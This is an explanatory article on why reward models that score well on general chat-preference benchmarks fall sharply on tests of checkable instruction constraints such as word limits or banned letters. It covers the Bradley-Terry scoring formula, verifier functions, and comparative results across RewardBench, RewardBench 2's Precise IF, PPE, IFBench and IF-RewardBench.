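# Why reward models that score well on general chat preferences can fall sharply on instruction-constraint preferences

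## How does a reward model judge an answer, and what is a checkable constraint?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores responses to a prompt to predict which one people would prefer. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, build reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can choose between two answers. Reward models became common through a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model then learns to produce answers that score well. Reward models that reliably pick the better answer to ordinary chat requests can do far worse when the better answer is the one that follows an explicit instruction, such as a word limit or a banned letter.

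### From comparisons to scores

The training data for a reward model is a large pile of comparisons. Each one holds a prompt and two responses, and a person, or sometimes another language model, has marked one response as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". To turn these marks into scores, developers borrow a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It starts from the assumption that every item has a hidden strength, a positive number, and that an item beats its rival with a probability equal to its own strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, rewrites each strength as e raised to the power of a score, which allows scores of any size, negative ones included. If two answers have scores a and b, the probability that people prefer the answer with score a is

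P = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Suppose two answers to the same prompt score 2.0 and 1.0. Since e^2.0 is about 7.39 and e^1.0 is about 2.72, the reward model predicts a 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%, chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. Scores of 102 and 101, or −5 and −6, also give 73%, because only the gap between the scores matters. A score of 2.0 is therefore informative only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

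Training makes the choices in the data as probable as possible under this formula. The quantity that training brings down, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual choice. With a as the score of the chosen answer and b as the score of the rejected one,

loss = −log P = log(1 + e^(b − a))

If the annotator chose the answer with score 2.0, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator chose the answer with score 1.0, to which the reward model had given only a 27% probability of being chosen, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes on the gap between the two scores about 2.7 times as strongly. Training repeats such corrections over many pairs. In *REWARDBENCH 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained their reward models on two collections of about 80,000 and 270,000 pairs. GPT-4o, a language model, labeled the larger collection.

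The label on a pair records which answer won but not why. One annotator may pick an answer because it keeps to a word limit and another because of its friendly tone, and both choices enter the loss in the same form. Some annotators also grade how much better the chosen answer is, but according to Lambert, most developers reduce these grades to chosen and rejected. Meta's Llama 2 team used the size of the preference as a margin in the loss, but the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing gains.

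### Scalar reward models and generative judges

Developers usually build a reward model by adding a small layer to an existing language model. The language model reads the prompt and response together, and the added layer converts the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a single number. This design, called a scalar reward model, produces the number in one pass without writing any reasoning, so it can't write out the prompt's requirements or count anything in text before scoring the response.

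A generative judge is a language model that writes its verdict as text. It may be a general model prompted to judge or a model trained for judging. Lambert reproduces a well-known judging prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench. Under this prompt, the judge must choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions and answers the question, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge must also give a short explanation before the verdict, and must not let the order or length of the answers influence its choice. Following instructions is one of the criteria, but a fluent, detailed answer can meet several of the others without doing so.

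A generative judge works from a prompt, which researchers can vary. Malik and colleagues tried two versions. In one, the judge saw four answers at once and named the best. In the other, it rated one answer at a time from 1 to 10, and the researchers treated the rating like a reward score. These ratings were coarse, and several answers to the same prompt often got the same number. Researchers can also ask a generative judge a much narrower question, such as whether an answer stays under 100 words. A scalar reward model does not have this flexibility, so *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used dedicated reward models only to judge whole responses.

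### Training and best-of-N sampling

Developers use the scores in two main ways, the first of which is training. The language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This cycle repeats over thousands of batches or more. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the language model drifts away from a frozen copy of its starting version, because the score only approximates what people want, and training can raise the score without improving the answers.

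The other use, best-of-N sampling, leaves the weights unchanged. The language model generates N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user gets the highest-scoring response. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on each query, often rely on related techniques. Rejection sampling is similar, but it then trains the language model on the highest-scoring responses.

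When a reward model ranks answers wrongly in best-of-N sampling, one user gets a worse answer. If it repeats the same error over many prompts in training, the language model will write that kind of worse answer more often afterwards.

### Constraints and the programs that check them

Many prompts contain both a task and constraints, which are requirements the user adds on the form or content of the answer. In the prompt "Summarise this letter in fewer than fifty words", the task is to summarise the letter and the constraint is the word limit. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) describes precise instruction following as performing a task while keeping to one or more constraints on the output, such as answering only with yes or no.

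A constraint is checkable if a short program can test whether a response meets it. The idea of building a whole test from such constraints goes back to IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) to test the models that write answers, not reward models. Before that, according to *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), researchers had relied largely on human preferences or on language models as judges, which were expensive and made results hard to reproduce. Zhou and colleagues wrote 541 prompts around 25 types of instruction, including a minimum number of sentences, a fixed number of bullet points, a list of forbidden words, all lower case and no commas. Random combinations can contradict each other (for example, five paragraphs in under twenty words), so the researchers used a language model to remove illogical prompts and then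 reviewed the rest by hand. Pyatkin and colleagues later added 58 harder constraints, one of which requires two declarative sentences for every question.

The program that does the testing is a verifier function. Malik and colleagues give "Answer without the letter u" as an example of a precise instruction, and a verifier for it needs only one line of Python:

`return "u" not in response.lower()`

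The function converts the response to lower case, so that a capital U also counts, and looks for the letter u. It returns true if the letter is absent and false otherwise. The result is the same on every run and involves no opinion. But the function checks only for the letter, so the response "No" passes whatever the question was.

Even simple checks can give the wrong result. Zhou and colleagues describe an email that ends with the required sentence, but in bold type. The asterisks that mark the bold type break the match, so a naive program reports a failure. Zhou and colleagues therefore compute a second, "loose" result. The program tries every combination of three edits (removing the asterisks, the first line and the last line), which gives eight versions including the original. If any version passes, the response passes. When the letter u is banned, for example, a response can pass despite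 a harmless opening such as "Sure, here it is:". But the loose check can also miss a real violation if the only u is in the last line.

Other constraints are hard to check this way. Zhou and colleagues themselves give "write with a funny tone" as an example with no clear standard. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) call requirements on surface form, such as length and format, hard constraints, and requirements on meaning or style soft constraints. Some soft constraints are more subjective than others. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) tests tone and topic, which it treats as the least subjective semantic constraints, but leaves out clarity and fluency because people disagree too much about them. Researchers need people to label soft constraints. Where no ready-made script existed, Wen and colleagues recruited 22 students and had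 two of them judge each response independently, with a third person spot-checking the judgments and settling disagreements.

Checkable constraints are only a convenient sample of what users ask for. They are useful for testing reward models because whether a response meets one does not depend on taste, so when a judge and a verifier disagree about this, the verifier is nearly always right.

### One prompt, two answers

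A constraint can conflict with the ordinary signs of quality, as in the invented prompt "Why does bread rise? Answer without the letter u."

| | Text of the answer | Verifier result |
|---|---|---|
| Polished answer | Bread rises thanks to yeast, a tiny living organism. As it feeds on the starch in the wheat, it releases carbon dioxide, and kneading gives the mix a soft, elastic web that traps this gas in many small pockets. The oven's heat then makes each pocket swell, which is why a good loaf comes out so light and airy. | 0 (broken) |
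| Plain answer | Yeast in the mix gives off gas. The gas cannot escape, so the loaf swells. | 1 (kept) |

The polished answer has 59 words and one u, in "out", while the plain answer has 15 words and no u. Most readers would probably choose the polished answer if the prompt lacked its second sentence, because that answer explains more and reads better. But the prompt includes that sentence, so only the plain answer does everything the user asked. If a reward model scores the polished answer 2.0 and the plain one 1.0, it predicts a 73% chance that people will prefer the answer that breaks the rule, and best-of-N sampling over these two responses would return that answer.

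A good explanation with one stray letter could be worth more to a real user than a thin one without it. Malik and colleagues do not claim to know in advance whether a poor response that keeps the constraint is better than a good one that breaks it. Some constraints make this conflict severe. Pyatkin and colleagues imagine a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice, a rule that would nearly ruin the recipe. The bread pair deliberately exaggerates the difference in quality. Malik and colleagues took all the answers to a given prompt from the same language model to keep that difference out of their scores.

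### Counting a judge's successes

Pairwise accuracy is the share of response pairs in which the judge scores the correct response higher. In a test of checkable constraints, the correct response is the one that passed the verifier. A judge that scored the polished bread answer higher would get that pair wrong. Random guessing gives 50%, so an accuracy of 55% is only slightly better than chance.

Best-of-4 accuracy measures how often a judge scores one correct response above three wrong ones, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. For the bread prompt, the plain answer must outscore three answers that each contain a u, and outscoring only two of them earns no credit. Malik and colleagues chose this format partly because a lower chance level leaves more room between guessing and a perfect score. When a generative judge's ratings tie for first place and the correct response is among those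 tied, they give partial credit: a half for a two-way tie, a third for a three-way tie and a quarter for a four-way tie. Best-of-4 and pairwise accuracies are not directly comparable, because a score of 40% is well above the 25% chance level for four responses but below the 50% chance level for two.

Neither measure uses the order of the responses below the top. Kendall's tau does. It compares two rankings of the same responses, for instance the judge's and one from human annotators, by going through every possible pair. In its simplest form,

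tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four responses make six pairs. If the judge's ranking agrees with the human ranking on five pairs and reverses one, tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and a judge that ranks at random averages 0. When there are no ties, a tau of 0.6 means the two rankings agree on 80% of pairs, so a tau looks lower than the equivalent pairwise accuracy.

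Wen and colleagues use a variant, tau-b, that corrects for ties. Ties arise easily when a judge's score is the share of constraints a response keeps, since two responses may each break one. On the human side of the comparison, one response ranks above another only if it keeps every constraint the other keeps and at least one more. This strict rule doesn't rank a response that keeps the word limit but uses a banned letter against one that avoids the letter but runs too long.

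## How far do scores fall, and on which tests?

The high scores come mainly from *RewardBench*, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in March 2024 as the first benchmark for reward models. Each item pairs a prompt with a better and a worse answer, so guessing gives 50%. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,985 prompts and describes four parts. Chat takes pairs from existing chatbot evaluations, with hand-checked labels. Chat Hard relies on adversarial pairs from the LLMBar dataset. Safety tests whether a reward model scores a refusal higher for harmful requests and an answer higher for harmless ones. Reasoning includes pairs of correct and buggy programs.

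The overall score is the average of the four parts. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025) lists Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters, at 95.8% on Chat, 87.3% on Chat Hard, 90.8% on Safety and 96.2% on Reasoning, or 92.5% overall. *Amulet* (2025) reports that INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, led the ranking in May 2025. It scored 95.1% on the public leaderboard. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, also in the top ten, scored 94.3%, and the much smaller ArmoRM-Llama3-8B scored 90.4%.

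Chat Hard already tests one kind of instruction following. In the LLMBar method, which Malik and colleagues describe and borrowed for their own benchmark, a language model rewrites the prompt slightly, and an answer to the rewritten prompt becomes a wrong answer to the original. A reward model that scores high on such pairs can usually spot a fluent answer to the wrong request. Four later tests measure a separate ability, which is to detect an answer that is six words too long.

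### RewardBench 2 Precise IF

Precise IF is one of six parts of RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues took unpublished prompts that real people had typed into a chatbot and added to each a constraint from the collection by Pyatkin and colleagues. They manually removed combinations that made no sense, such as a rule that all variable names should be in camelCase added to a prompt that doesn't ask for code.

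Five strong language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then answered the prompts. Nobody told them to make mistakes, so the violations in the test are ones that good models make when they try to comply. Verifier functions sorted the answers by whether they followed the constraint, and each item combines one answer that follows it with three that break it. The researchers also checked every item to confirm that following the constraint had not made the answer worse in some other way. They dropped the constraints that did the most damage, such as requiring each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. The finished test has 160 prompts.

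INF-ORM scores 95.1% on the first RewardBench but ranks the compliant answer first on 67 of the instruction-constraint prompts, or 41.9%. Guessing would get 40 right on average. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 falls from 94.3% to 37.5%, and ArmoRM's scores on the two leaderboards fall from 90.4% to 41.9%.

Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. INF-ORM fits this closely, averaging 76.5% over the six parts, but it scores 41.9% on Precise IF, about 35 points below that average. The same model scores 96.4% on Safety and 90.3% on Focus, the part that uses the LLMBar method. All three parts have one correct answer among four, so that format can't be the only reason for the low Precise IF score. Precise IF is also the lowest of the six scores for all 21 models in the paper's table of top performers.

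Only three of the 21 models in the 2026 version's table score below 40% on Precise IF, and the median is 45.0%, although the paper still states that leading models are below 40%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a later model from the Skywork series, has the highest score, 66.3%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (61.9%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (57.5%) come next. Both are general language models used as generative judges, which write their verdicts in text. Not all generative judges score well, though. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 41.9%, the same as INF-ORM. Malik and colleagues prompted each generative judge in two ways and reported the better score.

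These differences are much smaller on the first RewardBench. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists the best model in its main series at 96.4% on that benchmark and three others at between 93.0% and 93.7%. On Precise IF, the best model scores 66.3% and the same three score between 45.6% and 50.0%. Its lead over them is about three points on the first RewardBench and 16 to 21 points on Precise IF.

### The IFEval part of Preference Proxy Evaluations

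Precise IF scores are hard to compare with those from the first RewardBench because the format differs as well as the content. An earlier test, part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), kept the paired format, in which random guessing scores 50%. Frick and colleagues built PPE to predict which reward models produce good language models when used in training.

The researchers took prompts from IFEval, Zhou and colleagues' test of writing models, and generated 32 answers to each prompt from each of four fairly small language models: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. IFEval's own programs marked every answer. The researchers discarded a prompt if fewer than 10% or more than 90% of a model's answers passed, because such prompts are of little use for testing the judge. They kept 128 prompts for each model and drew five pairs from each prompt, each with one passing and one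 failing answer. This gave 2,560 pairs, far more than in any other test of checkable constraints discussed here. As in Precise IF, both answers in a pair come from the same model and the errors occurred naturally.

The best of the nine reward models, InternLM2-7B-Reward, picks the compliant answer in only 64% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which scores 92.5% on the first RewardBench, gets 61%. ArmoRM gets 58%, and the first version of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gets 54%. General language models did no better as judges in 2024. Claude 3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B all scored between 56% and 58% with either of two judging prompts. These pairs test IFEval's constraints, which are older and mostly simpler than the ones in Precise IF.

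Reward models also do poorly on some problems that don't involve constraints. PPE has four other parts, in which the correct answer is the one with the right solution to a problem. All nine reward models did slightly worse on one of these, a set of very difficult science questions called GPQA, than on IFEval. They scored between 53% and 59% on GPQA, and between 63% and 79% on MATH, a set of competition problems. It is strange that GPQA and IFEval are about equally hard for reward models, because judging a GPQA answer takes expert knowledge, while most people could settle an IFEval pair by counting or searching.

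PPE also includes 16,038 pairs of answers on which visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, had voted. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scores 62.1% on these pairs, about 30 points below its 92.5% on the first RewardBench. This drop is about as large as the one on IFEval, although constraints play no special role in these pairs. The two results don't have the same meaning, because voters disagree with one another and no judge could agree with all of them, while the IFEval labels come from programs. Still, the 92.5% evidently reflects clear-cut pairs and overstates how well the model predicts what people choose in general.

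Frick and colleagues found another sign of this when they trained language models with several reward models and put the trained models on Chatbot Arena. Among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to produce less popular language models.

### IFBench (reward models)

The tests described so far count an answer as wrong whether it misses one requirement or several. Peng and colleagues separated these cases in IFBench, their 2025 test of reward models. They sampled 500 short instructions from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and used GPT-4o to add three to five constraints to each. The constraints cover content, style, length, keywords and format. GPT-4o worked them into the instruction as one or two sentences, so a judge has to find the requirements in running text. GPT-4o also filtered out instructions that contradicted themselves,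 which left 444.

GPT-4o then wrote eight answers to each instruction. In each pair, the chosen answer satisfies every constraint. The rejected one breaks exactly one constraint in 264 pairs, two in 133, and three or more in 47. A simple program cannot check two of the five constraint categories, content and style, and the labels come from an automatic process with no human review. IFBench labels are therefore less certain than those of Precise IF or PPE, and some of the errors counted against reward models may be labeling mistakes.

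All six reward models do worse when the rejected answer breaks fewer constraints. INF-ORM scores 78.7% when that answer breaks at least three, 69.2% when it breaks two and 53.8% when it breaks one. The last score is 142 correct choices out of 264, ten more than guessing would yield on average. The first version of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B has the steepest drop, from 87.2% to 56.1%. ArmoRM falls less, from 72.3% to 59.5%, so it beats INF-ORM, a model almost nine times its size, on pairs with a single violation.

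An answer that ignores three requirements may well be worse in other ways too, and a judge could then reject it without checking any of the requirements. When an answer violates only one, the judge has fewer signs that it is worse. These single-violation pairs are the closest in IFBench to Precise IF, which adds one constraint to each prompt. They make up 59% of IFBench's 444 pairs, so INF-ORM's overall accuracy is only 61%.

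Among the judges without added programs for checking constraints, two models trained to reason at length before answering score highest on the hardest pairs. OpenAI's o3-mini scores 81.9%, 76.3% and 64.6% on the three groups, and DeepSeek-R1 scores 72.3%, 74.4% and 64.0%. GPT-4o, which judged its own answers, drops from 85.1% to 54.4%, a pattern much closer to that of a reward model.

### IF-RewardBench

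Wen and colleagues thought the earlier tests were too narrow because they use single prompts and mostly constraints that a program can check. Their own test, IF-RewardBench (March 2026), started with about 24,600 instructions from real applications, 14 existing benchmarks and a language model that wrote additional complex ones. Several rounds of filtering left 842. Of these, 393 are single prompts and 202 belong to longer conversations, in which a constraint from an earlier turn can still apply. The other 247 include a system prompt, which gives the chatbot standing instructions that take priority over what the user asks. Each instruction has 5.4 constraints on average, ranging from word counts to style and social situation.

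For each instruction, one of 16 language models wrote eight answers. Scripts and the student annotators labeled every answer on every constraint, and the researchers formed pairs by the strict rule described earlier. Annotators then reviewed the pairs and removed doubtful ones, such as those where both answers broke a constraint but one broke it less badly. They also rejected a pair if the losing answer was better written, or if the two differed greatly in style or format. They kept about 71% of the pairs, leaving 9,145 pairs and 6,011 answers.

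A judge must rank all the answers to an instruction, and its score is Kendall's tau. The best dedicated reward model is again Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, but its average tau is only 0.133. Without ties, that would mean agreement on about 57% of pairs. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2, which Malik and colleagues trained, is second at 0.124, and LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B is third at 0.081. Reward models that write out their reasoning first do no better, and the best of them, RRM-32B, scores 0.072.

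Wen and colleagues conclude that no dedicated reward model exceeds 0.2. This is true of the averages, but the top two score 0.205 and 0.208 in the longer conversations. Reward models fail almost completely on instructions with a system prompt, where none scores above 0.054 and one scores slightly below zero.

Some general language models rank the same answers far better than the reward models do. Gemini 3 Flash scores 0.513 and GPT-5 mini 0.456. Others do no better, with Llama 3.3 70B at 0.054 and Qwen 2.5 72B at 0.048. People who worked through the list of constraints one at a time scored 0.755. The models had no such list, so 0.755 is only a rough indication of how far they could improve, but it shows that the labels are consistent enough for much higher scores.

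The researchers also asked which test best predicts a judge's usefulness in best-of-N sampling. They took 300 new instructions from a chat platform, generated eight answers to each, and had 15 judges choose among them. A judge's score on IF-RewardBench predicted the quality of its choices better than its score on any of the older tests. This is some evidence that the low scores matter in practice. But the team labeled the new answers with the same procedure it used for IF-RewardBench, which gave that benchmark an advantage over the older tests.

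### The same models on several tests

The table below lists dedicated reward models with scores on at least two of the five tests. The Precise IF scores come from Malik and colleagues, except ArmoRM's, which comes from the leaderboard. The IFBench scores come from Peng and colleagues, the PPE scores from Frick and colleagues, and the tau values from Wen and colleagues. All figures except tau are percentages. A dash means these sources have no score for that version of the model.

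| Reward model | First RewardBench (pairs) | Precise IF (best of 4) | IFBench (pairs): 3 or more / 2 / 1 constraints broken | PPE, IFEval part (pairs) | IF-RewardBench (tau) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chance level* | *50* | *25* | *50 / 50 / 50* | *50* | *0* |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 41.9 | 78.7 / 69.2 / 53.8 | – | – |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.4 | 41.9 | 72.3 / 66.2 / 59.5 | 58 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | – | 40.3 | 87.2 / 68.4 / 56.1 | 54 | – |
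| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 37.5 | – | – | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 42.5 | – | 61 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1 | – | 78.7 / 69.2 / 59.8 | – | – |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | – | – | 74.5 / 61.7 / 55.7 | 64 | – |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | – | – | 74.5 / 68.4 / 58.7 | 62 | 0.040 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | – | 54.4 | – | – | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | – | 41.9 | – | – | 0.124 |
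| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 93.0 | 45.6 | – | – | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 93.4 | 46.3 | – | – | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 50.0 | – | – | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 | 66.3 | – | – | 0.133 |

The fall appears on several benchmarks. Three research groups other than the RewardBench team, using different prompts, answers and labels, all found reward models much closer to chance than the first RewardBench would suggest. The pairwise results for 2024 models agree quite well, with every accuracy in the table between 53% and 64% on PPE and on the single-violation pairs of IFBench.

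The models that fall least are harder to name because they change with the test. Among reward models, the strongest candidate is Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, whose Precise IF score is 18 points below its RewardBench 2 average, compared with 35 points for INF-ORM and 38 for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2. It beats Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 by 24 points on Precise IF but only barely on IF-RewardBench. Whatever it learned about the constraints in Precise IF was of little use on IF-RewardBench, where the constraints are more varied and each instruction has several.

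Among generative judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro also stays within 18 points of its RewardBench 2 average. DeepSeek-R1 loses only eight points on IFBench between the easiest and the hardest pairs, partly because it scores lower than most on the easiest. More recent judges' scores may hardly fall at all on the older tests. Wen and colleagues ran five judges on several benchmarks, comparing two answers at a time, and found that the stronger judges' scores on Precise IF approached the maximum. The five judges' average accuracy was lowest on IF-RewardBench.

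## How much of the fall comes from the way the tests are built?

INF-ORM scores 95.1% on the first RewardBench and 41.9% on Precise IF, a fall of 53 points, but the two tests differ in more than their subject. RewardBench offers two answers to choose from, while Precise IF offers four. The answers also come from different kinds of sources, Precise IF has only 160 prompts, and RewardBench may be too easy. A sceptic could argue that these differences produce most of the fall. The published scores are detailed enough to estimate roughly how much each one contributes.

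### From four answers to two

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a study of how mistakes in rewards affect training, defines ranking accuracy as the share of examples in which one better answer outscores all K worse ones. Pairwise accuracy is the case K = 1 and best-of-4 accuracy is the case K = 3, so it makes sense to ask what pairwise accuracy corresponds to a best-of-4 accuracy of 41.9%.

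Treating the three comparisons as independent overestimates how often a judge wins each one. Under that assumption, a judge that wins each comparison with probability p wins all three with probability p³, so a score of 0.419 implies that p is about 0.75. The same calculation gives 0.63 for guessing, which picks the correct one of four answers 25% of the time but wins only 50% of pairs. The comparisons are not independent because all three involve the correct answer's score, so a correct answer that happens to score high tends to beat every rival, while one that happens to score low tends to lose to several.

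A second estimate allows for this. Suppose that the scores of wrong answers follow a bell curve, and that the scores of correct answers follow a curve of the same width, shifted upwards by d standard deviations. Then

pairwise accuracy = Φ(d / √2)

best-of-4 accuracy = ∫ φ(x − d) Φ(x)³ dx

φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of its area that lies below x. For every score x that the correct answer could get, the second formula multiplies the likelihood of x by the chance that all three wrong answers score lower, then adds up the results. With d = 0, the formulas give 50% and 25%, the rates for random guessing. A best-of-4 accuracy of 41.9% requires a d of about 0.58, which corresponds to ranking 66% of pairs correctly.

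The table applies both estimates to INF-ORM's scores on four parts of RewardBench 2. All figures are percentages.

| Part of RewardBench 2 | Best of 4 (measured) | Pairs, if comparisons are independent | Pairs, with bell-curve scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Guessing* | *25* | *63* | *50* |
| Precise IF | 41.9 | 75 | 66 |
| Math | 69.9 | 89 | 85 |
| Factuality | 74.1 | 90 | 88 |
| Focus | 90.3 | 97 | 96 |

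When both scores are expressed as pairwise accuracy, INF-ORM falls from 95% to about 66%, or 29 points instead of 53. That is still a large drop, from one mistake in 20 pairs to one in three. A reward model that wins 95% of pairs should score about 88% on a best-of-4 test of the same difficulty, so the extra answers alone would lower its score by only about seven points.

The 66% figure is only approximate, because real scores may not follow bell curves. The IFEval part of PPE uses real pairs, so it offers a partial check. Three reward models that score between 40% and 43% on Precise IF, which converts to 65% or 66% of pairs, score between 54% and 61% on PPE's IFEval pairs. The two tests use different constraints, so their scores need not match, but the results on real pairs don't suggest that the best-of-4 format makes reward models look worse than they are.

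Ignoring ties, a tau converts to a share of pairs ranked correctly as (1 + tau) / 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B's 0.133 on IF-RewardBench is equivalent to 57% of pairs, and its score of about 66% on Precise IF to about 83%. The two results are still about 26 points apart once both are in the same unit.

Conflicting instructions in IF-RewardBench do push tau down. About a fifth of its instructions with system prompts come from IHEval, an earlier benchmark in which the system prompt and the user often make incompatible demands. The system prompt should take priority, but Wen and colleagues found that most judges preferred the answer that followed the user. On the IHEval instructions, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has a tau of −0.489, so it picks the wrong answer in about three pairs out of four. A judge could misunderstand whose instruction takes priority and still check every constraint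 correctly. Without those instructions, the model's tau on system prompts would rise from 0.039 to roughly 0.17. Its overall average would rise only to about 0.18, or 59% of pairs judged correctly, because IHEval supplies a small part of the benchmark.

### What the Focus scores rule out

Focus has the same four-answer format as Precise IF, yet INF-ORM's score on Focus is equivalent to ranking 96% of pairs correctly, almost exactly its score on the first RewardBench. The gap between Focus and Precise IF is even wider for other reward models. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B scores 97.6% on Focus and 45.0% on Precise IF, and QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 95.4% and 37.2%.

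The contrast also rules out unfamiliar prompts as the cause of the fall, since both parts use unpublished prompts from real users. It does not show that the two parts are otherwise equally hard. The wrong answers in Focus can be off topic throughout because Malik and colleagues deliberately generated them from altered prompts, while a violation in Precise IF may be a single letter. A judge with only a rough idea of what the user wanted could do well on Focus and still be unable to detect that letter.

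Deliberate mistakes are probably easier to spot in general. While building the Factuality part, Malik and colleagues compared language models' natural wrong answers with ones from models told to insert subtle errors. The natural ones were harder for reward models. Frick and colleagues had already criticized earlier tests, whose makers often altered a good answer or its prompt to force an error, because they considered such errors unrepresentative of what a reward model encounters in training. Precise IF uses only natural wrong answers, while Focus uses none.

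Math is a fairer comparison here because its wrong answers are also natural, it has the same format, and the researchers checked every item by hand. INF-ORM scores 69.9% on Math, which converts to 85% of pairs, 19 points above Precise IF. So natural errors could explain some of the gap between Focus and Precise IF, but not a good deal of it. However, Precise IF is also unusual in that each set of four answers has a single author.

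### Why one model writes all four answers

General preference benchmarks often compare answers from different language models. Much of the chat data in the first RewardBench, for example, comes from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which compare chatbots. The better answer in such a pair often comes from the stronger chatbot, and it may be clearer, more accurate and more faithful to the instructions. A reward model can then pick the better answer by detecting any one of these advantages.

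Pairing a strong model's answers with a weak model's can inflate scores on a test of constraints. In an invented example, the strong model keeps a given constraint 70% of the time and the weak one 40%. Each answers the same prompts once, and the test uses only the pairs in which exactly one answer complies. Only the strong model complies in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of all pairs, and only the weak model in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. A judge that ignores the constraint and always prefers the strong model's prose therefore picks the compliant answer in 42 of every 54 usable pairs, or 78%. If both answers came from the same model, that preference would not help, and the judge would score about 50%.

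This is why Malik and colleagues regard answers from a single model as essential to a fair Precise IF. They do not apply this rule to most other parts of RewardBench 2, including Factuality, where they mix answers from several models. When all four answers come from one model, a reward model's bias towards the language model it was built from also has little effect on its choice. Malik and colleagues found this slight bias in each reward model they tested on answers by eight language models to 977 prompts.

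The test is also more realistic when one model writes all the answers, as is normally the case in best-of-N sampling and in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) warns that accuracy on benchmark answers may be misleading when those answers differ substantially from the output of the model being trained. By this standard, Precise IF is the more relevant test, and the first RewardBench makes reward models look better than they are.

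There is some evidence that having one model write all the answers matters less than the invented example suggests. For Factuality, Malik and colleagues built one version with answers from a mix of models and another in which each set of four answers came from one model. They found no clear difference in difficulty, and scores on the two versions correlated above 0.85. They report no such comparison for Precise IF, and the result may not carry over, because they see the trade-off between answering well and keeping a constraint as a problem particular to Precise IF.

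That trade-off could also lower reward models' scores. Even when one model writes all four answers, following the constraint may make an answer worse, and a reward model that values quality would then appear to fail. To prevent this, Malik and colleagues dropped the constraints that most damaged the answers. Wen and colleagues removed pairs in which the losing answer was better written, yet reward models did even worse on their test. Reward models may still prefer the more polished answer in the remaining pairs, but that is a separate question.

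Length, at least, barely predicts the winner in two of these tests. In IF-RewardBench, winning answers average 1,276 characters and losing ones 1,248, and the winner is longer in 49% of pairs. On PPE's IFEval pairs, Frick and colleagues' length-only baseline scores 52%, while the first version of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a trained reward model, scores 54%.

### Sampling error

A test with 160 prompts gives imprecise scores. The usual 95% margin of error for INF-ORM's 41.9% is

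1.96 × √(0.419 × 0.581 / 160) = 0.076

or about eight points either way, from 34% to 50%. In pairs, the range runs from about 59% to 72%. The lower end is still above chance, and the upper end is far below the 88% that a model with 95% pairwise accuracy should reach. Bad luck with the choice of prompts therefore cannot explain the fall.

Sampling error can easily explain small differences between models. For two models scoring near 42%, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 points, or somewhat less if they tend to fail on the same prompts. ArmoRM's 41.9% and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2's 37.5% differ by seven prompts, which is weak evidence of which model is better. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B's lead of more than 15 points over the next best model in its main series is large enough to reflect a real difference.

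Small technical differences also affect scores. Wen and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 on the same prompts as Malik and colleagues and got 38.8% instead of 41.9%. The gap is five prompts for one model on one test, and presumably comes from software or settings.

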